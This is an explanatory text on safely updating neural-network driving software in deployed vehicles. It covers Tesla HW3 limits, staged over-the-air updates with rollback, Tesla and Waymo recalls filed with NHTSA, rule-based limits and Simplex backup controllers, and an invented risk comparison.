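Some Tesla cars cannot run the company's current driving model, a neural network. *Tesla HW3* (Schock, 2026) reports that Elon Musk discussed the cars' computer, HW3, which was introduced in 2019, at a shareholder meeting. He said it has only an eighth of the effective memory bandwidth of the current computer, AI4. Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a processor can read and write its memory. Musk blamed a controller fault and said the figure should have been a third. If AI4 needed 20 milliseconds to read a network's parameters for each image, HW3 would need 160 and could process only about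 six images a second.

Musk called this a fundamental limitation, and cars with HW3 will not get unsupervised driving. Schock considers the hardware upgrade that Tesla announced in April practically ruled out. Owners are to get a discount or a transfer of the software package they bought, but Tesla has not yet stated the terms.

These cars had already been on version 12.6 for 16 months, according to 凤凰网's *主板烧到96℃能煎蛋！特斯拉老车主破大防* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on the American site Electrek. In the summer of 2026 Tesla sent them V14 Lite, a "distilled" version of its newer model, meaning a smaller network trained to imitate the larger one. Engineers have to test the smaller network separately.

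Within two weeks of the wide release on 21 July, owners were reporting overheated computers. 凤凰网's *特斯拉FSD升级引HW3电脑过热故障，400万车主存隐患* (2026) describes readings of up to 96°C. A warning appears above 90°C, and the driver-assistance system then switches off until the computer cools. A few computers failed completely. About four million cars have HW3. Tesla has not confirmed any link with the update, and the same fault occurred before it, usually because of low coolant or a blocked radiator. The reports therefore do not establish that the heavier network caused the overheating, but they are a good reason to measure temperatures in old cars, including badly maintained ones, before increasing the load on their computers.

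Engineers have to support more versions of a model when products stay in service for a long time. Suppose the invented manufacturer's cars last 15 years, and it changes the processor every five years and offers two cameras with each, so that six combinations are on the road. With four updates a year, it has to test 24 device models a year instead of four. It must also keep test hardware for each combination, along with converters and compilers that still produce software for that hardware. It could stop updating the oldest cars, but then any known faults in them would remain.

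### Slow connections and interrupted installations

At one megabit per second, a 10 MB network takes 80 seconds to download. If the manufacturer has to send all of a car's software, say 2 GB, the download takes almost four and a half hours, which is longer than most journeys. Engineers can shorten the download for ordinary software by sending only the parts that changed, but this helps less with a retrained network because retraining usually changes nearly all the parameters.

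Some cars will not finish the download for weeks, perhaps because their owners park underground. If 3% of 100,000 cars still do not have the update after a month, 3,000 cars are being driven with the old fault. The manufacturer therefore needs a safety case for both versions, and both must work with any maps or online services that the cars share.

An installation can also stop halfway. Suppose a car's battery fails when the computer has overwritten 6 of the detector's 10 MB. The file now holds new parameters for the early layers and old ones for the later layers. An ordinary program in that state would probably crash, which makes the problem obvious. The network could still run, because it can compute with almost any numbers in the right format, but its scores would be meaningless. The computer should therefore verify the whole file's checksum before using any of it.

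### A safe update, step by step

A careful update works like this:

1. **Signed package.** The manufacturer packs the parameters, the code and a list of compatible hardware together and signs the package with a secret key. The car checks the signature with a matching public key. A valid signature shows that the package came from the manufacturer and that nobody has altered it, but not that the network is safe.
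2. **Compatibility check.** The car compares its processor, camera, software versions and free storage with the list. It rejects the package if anything does not match.
3. **Second storage slot.** The car writes the new version to spare storage while the old version keeps running. If the power fails, a complete old version is still there.
4. **Self-test.** While the car is parked, the new version processes a few stored images. The computer compares the outputs with those that engineers recorded on identical hardware, and measures the time taken.
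5. **Switch.** If the test succeeds, the car uses the new version from the next start. If that version repeatedly fails to start, the car returns to the old one by itself.
6. **Staged release.** The manufacturer sends the update to a small share of cars first and watches for unusual braking, slow responses, high temperatures and customer complaints. It includes more cars only if these look normal.
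7. **Rollback.** The old version stays in its slot for a while, so that the manufacturer can tell the cars to return to it.

The self-test has to be small because two hundred uncompressed colour images of 224 by 224 pixels take up 30 MB, three times as much as the 8-bit detector. Twenty images would take up 3 MB. They could reveal a damaged file or the wrong step sizes, but not a rise in missed wheelchair users from 4% to 6%, so the manufacturer has to check for such a rise before release.

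A staged release is also better at finding common faults than rare ones. If 1,000 cars each drive 30 miles a day for a week, they cover 210,000 miles. If no car brakes needlessly, the failure-free rule shows only that needless braking happens less than once in 70,000 miles, at 95% confidence. Dangerous misses may be far rarer than that, so the release may not reveal them.

Manufacturers often release an update to remove a hazard, and rolling it back can restore that hazard. Suppose the old detector misses 25 of the 500 wheelchair cases, over the limit of 20, and the new one misses 12 but often brakes for shadows. Rolling back stops the false braking, but the detector again misses more wheelchair cases than the limit allows. Rolling back may also reopen a security hole, or the old detector may not work with camera software that has changed since. Before each release, engineers should decide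 which earlier versions are still acceptable. If none is, they need another fallback, such as switching the function off in the conditions where it fails.

### Two recalls by software update

In the United States, a vehicle manufacturer that finds a safety defect has to file a recall report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The remedy can be a software update, so the owner may not need to take the car to a dealer.

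NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021) contains Tesla's account of a fault caused by a software update. Late on 23 October 2021, Tesla sent the update to customers who were trying out its driver-assistance features early. By the next morning, some were reporting emergency braking and collision warnings for no reason. The recall covered 11,728 cars.

In this case, Tesla blamed a communication link between two chips, which the update had broken, rather than the neural networks' parameters. The fault appeared when a car woke from a mode in which one chip was asleep. The networks that processed video on that chip then ran less consistently than they should have and produced negative velocities for other vehicles, which could trigger the brakes. Testing the networks on stored images would probably not have revealed the fault, because it depended on what the car had been doing beforehand.

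Tesla responded within hours. It cancelled the update for cars that had not installed it, returned others to an earlier version, and switched off collision warnings and emergency braking where necessary. By Sunday evening its engineers could reproduce the fault at will. They tested a correction overnight and began sending it on Monday morning. Tesla had received 39 reports and knew of no crashes. By 12 November every affected car had the corrected software or a later version. The correction was quick partly because the engineers had to repair a communication link and did not need to retrain anything.

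American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out. On 20 August 2025, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, issued a software release that changed how its cars predicted what other road users would do next. The software also had a feature for getting out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that, after the release, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on because its software classified it as blocking a priority vehicle. The feature had not caused this behaviour before the prediction software changed. Waymo did not state whether either part used a neural network.

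Waymo had released the software widely by mid-September, and the first known failure came on 22 September. Its cars were covering about two million miles a week at the time, according to NHTSA. On 30 October the company decided to release a fix outside its normal schedule. After testing the fix, it updated all 3,067 vehicles in stages between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritized moving out of the way over staying stopped for the bus. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

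A year later, NHTSA opened a review of whether the remedy had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete. NHTSA has not reached a conclusion. Waymo replied that it had received no such citations since March 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

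At least one of the later incidents had a different cause. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus had its signals on. The worker wrongly answered "No" and the car drove past, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A software update can do what its engineers intended and still leave the hazard in place, because the car's behaviour also depends on people and on other components.

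### What a manufacturer can do without replacing the model

New limits on where and when a product operates can take effect within hours. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected deep water on a road with a 40 mph speed limit, slowed down and drove into it. Waymo changed its maps and weather controls the same day to keep its cars off faster roads when flood risk is high. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles and lists these restrictions as an interim remedy while the final remedy is still in development. Waymo did not state whether a neural network caused the fault.

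The restriction failed a month later, when another empty car got stuck on a flooded road in Atlanta. Waymo told reporters that the flooding began before any flash-flood advisory (AJC, *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods*, 2026). A restriction works only if the car or its operator can detect the forbidden conditions in time.

Operators also lose business when they restrict use. After the school-bus incidents, Austin's school district wanted Waymo to stop driving around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could ensure that its cars would obey the law (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). Waymo would have lost a few hours of service a day in those areas. The pause would have reduced the risk while engineers checked whether the update worked, though school buses also stop far from schools.

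**Rule-based limits** change what the car does with the network's output without changing the network. Kuwajima and colleagues suggest limiting a learned model with such rules and combining it with different kinds of components that can compensate for its errors. They would check the design before training by assuming a failure rate for the network and calculating how often the whole system would fail.

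The simplest rule for a detector is a lower threshold, which causes more false alarms. In the made-up detector with two weights, a wheelchair user and a parked bicycle both scored 0.60 after retraining, below the threshold of 0.65. With the threshold lowered to 0.58, the detector finds the wheelchair user, but the car also brakes for the bicycle. No threshold can separate the two, because the network gives them the same score. A rule that combines the network with radar might do better, but it would need its own tests.

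**A simpler backup controller** can take over when the network is about to do something dangerous. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, pair a neural network that controls a machine with a basic controller that engineers have proved safe. For a wheeled robot, the backup might only apply the brakes. Its stopping distance is:

> stopping distance = speed² ÷ (2 × maximum deceleration)

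A machine travelling at 20 metres per second and decelerating at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. The backup can prevent a collision only if it takes over while the nearest obstacle is more than 25 metres away, so a separate program checks each command from the network before the machine carries it out. If the program checks every tenth of a second, the obstacle is 26 metres away and the network commands the same speed, the gap would be 24 metres at the next check. The backup could not stop the machine in that distance, so the program rejects the command and the backup brakes immediately.

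In older designs, the backup stayed in control permanently once it took over. Phan and colleagues return control to the network if a simulation shows that returning control would not soon trigger another takeover, or if the machine is far enough from the danger limit. They also retrain the network while the backup is in control, which a manufacturer could not do if the network has to stay frozen after release.

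The backup requires extra computing and certification, and it will sometimes brake when the network would have steered safely around the obstacle. More importantly, it needs accurate data on where the obstacles are. Phan and colleagues assume that both controllers have full information about the state of the machine. If a pedestrian detector misses a wheelchair user and the backup relies on the same detector, the backup will not brake either. The backup therefore needs an independent sensor, which the manufacturer cannot add through an over-the-air update.

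**Withdrawal** means switching the function off. Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reports that Waymo halted service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston after the Atlanta flood, and that San Antonio had been without service since late April. Waymo's safety chief has said that its cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. If that is right, pedestrians are at greater risk when Waymo's passengers travel in ordinary cars instead.

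Switching off a faulty function that only assists the driver can easily do more harm than the fault itself. For example, a detector that misses 6% of wheelchair users still detects the other 94%, who would lose the protection of automatic emergency braking if the manufacturer switched it off.

### An untested update or a known fault

When a deployed model has a fault, customers remain exposed to it while engineers test an update. But an update that engineers have not tested properly may introduce a worse fault. The following numbers are **invented** to show how the two risks compare.

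A fleet drives 3 million miles a day, and a known fault causes one serious failure every 30 million miles, or 0.1 a day. Fully testing the update takes ten days, so waiting leads to one expected failure. Without those tests, there is a 5% chance that the update contains a new fault that causes one serious failure per million miles, or three a day. If the manufacturer needs ten days to notice and remove the new fault, it would cause 30 failures. Multiplying by the 5% chance gives 1.5 expected failures, so waiting is better. If the known fault were ten times as common, waiting would lead to ten expected failures, and releasing the update early would look better.

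The 5% is the weak point, because engineers have little basis for such a figure before testing, particularly for a retrained network. They can judge a small correction to ordinary code more easily. Waymo's school-bus fault led to 12 citations in about seven weeks, so the six days between the decision to send a correction and the first installations probably led to one or two more. It seems reasonable to accept that in order to test the correction first.

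A manufacturer does not have to choose between these two risks if a restriction can keep its cars away from the conditions that trigger the fault. Waymo used such a restriction in May 2026, after seven of its cars drove into freeway lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. It restricted freeway driving the next day and began installing new software four weeks later, on 16 June. Freeway trips resumed from 25 June, and the whole driverless fleet had the update by 29 June. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 vehicles and attributes the fault to poor recognition of construction zones, incorrect prioritization of hazards, or both. Waymo again did not say whether a neural network was responsible.

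Four weeks of work did not fully solve the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars were involved in eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. California barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo then stopped freeway driving throughout the United States. It filed a new recall covering 4,488 vehicles with two generations of its driving system. According to *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026), Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents but was still working on a remedy in late November.

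The riskiest step was the return to freeways, when Waymo lifted a restriction that worked and relied on an update that had seen little use. A manufacturer in the same position could lift the restriction in stages too, for example by allowing a few cars onto a few roads with a human driver ready to take over. It should also be ready to reimpose the restriction, because reverting to the previous software version would bring back the original fault.
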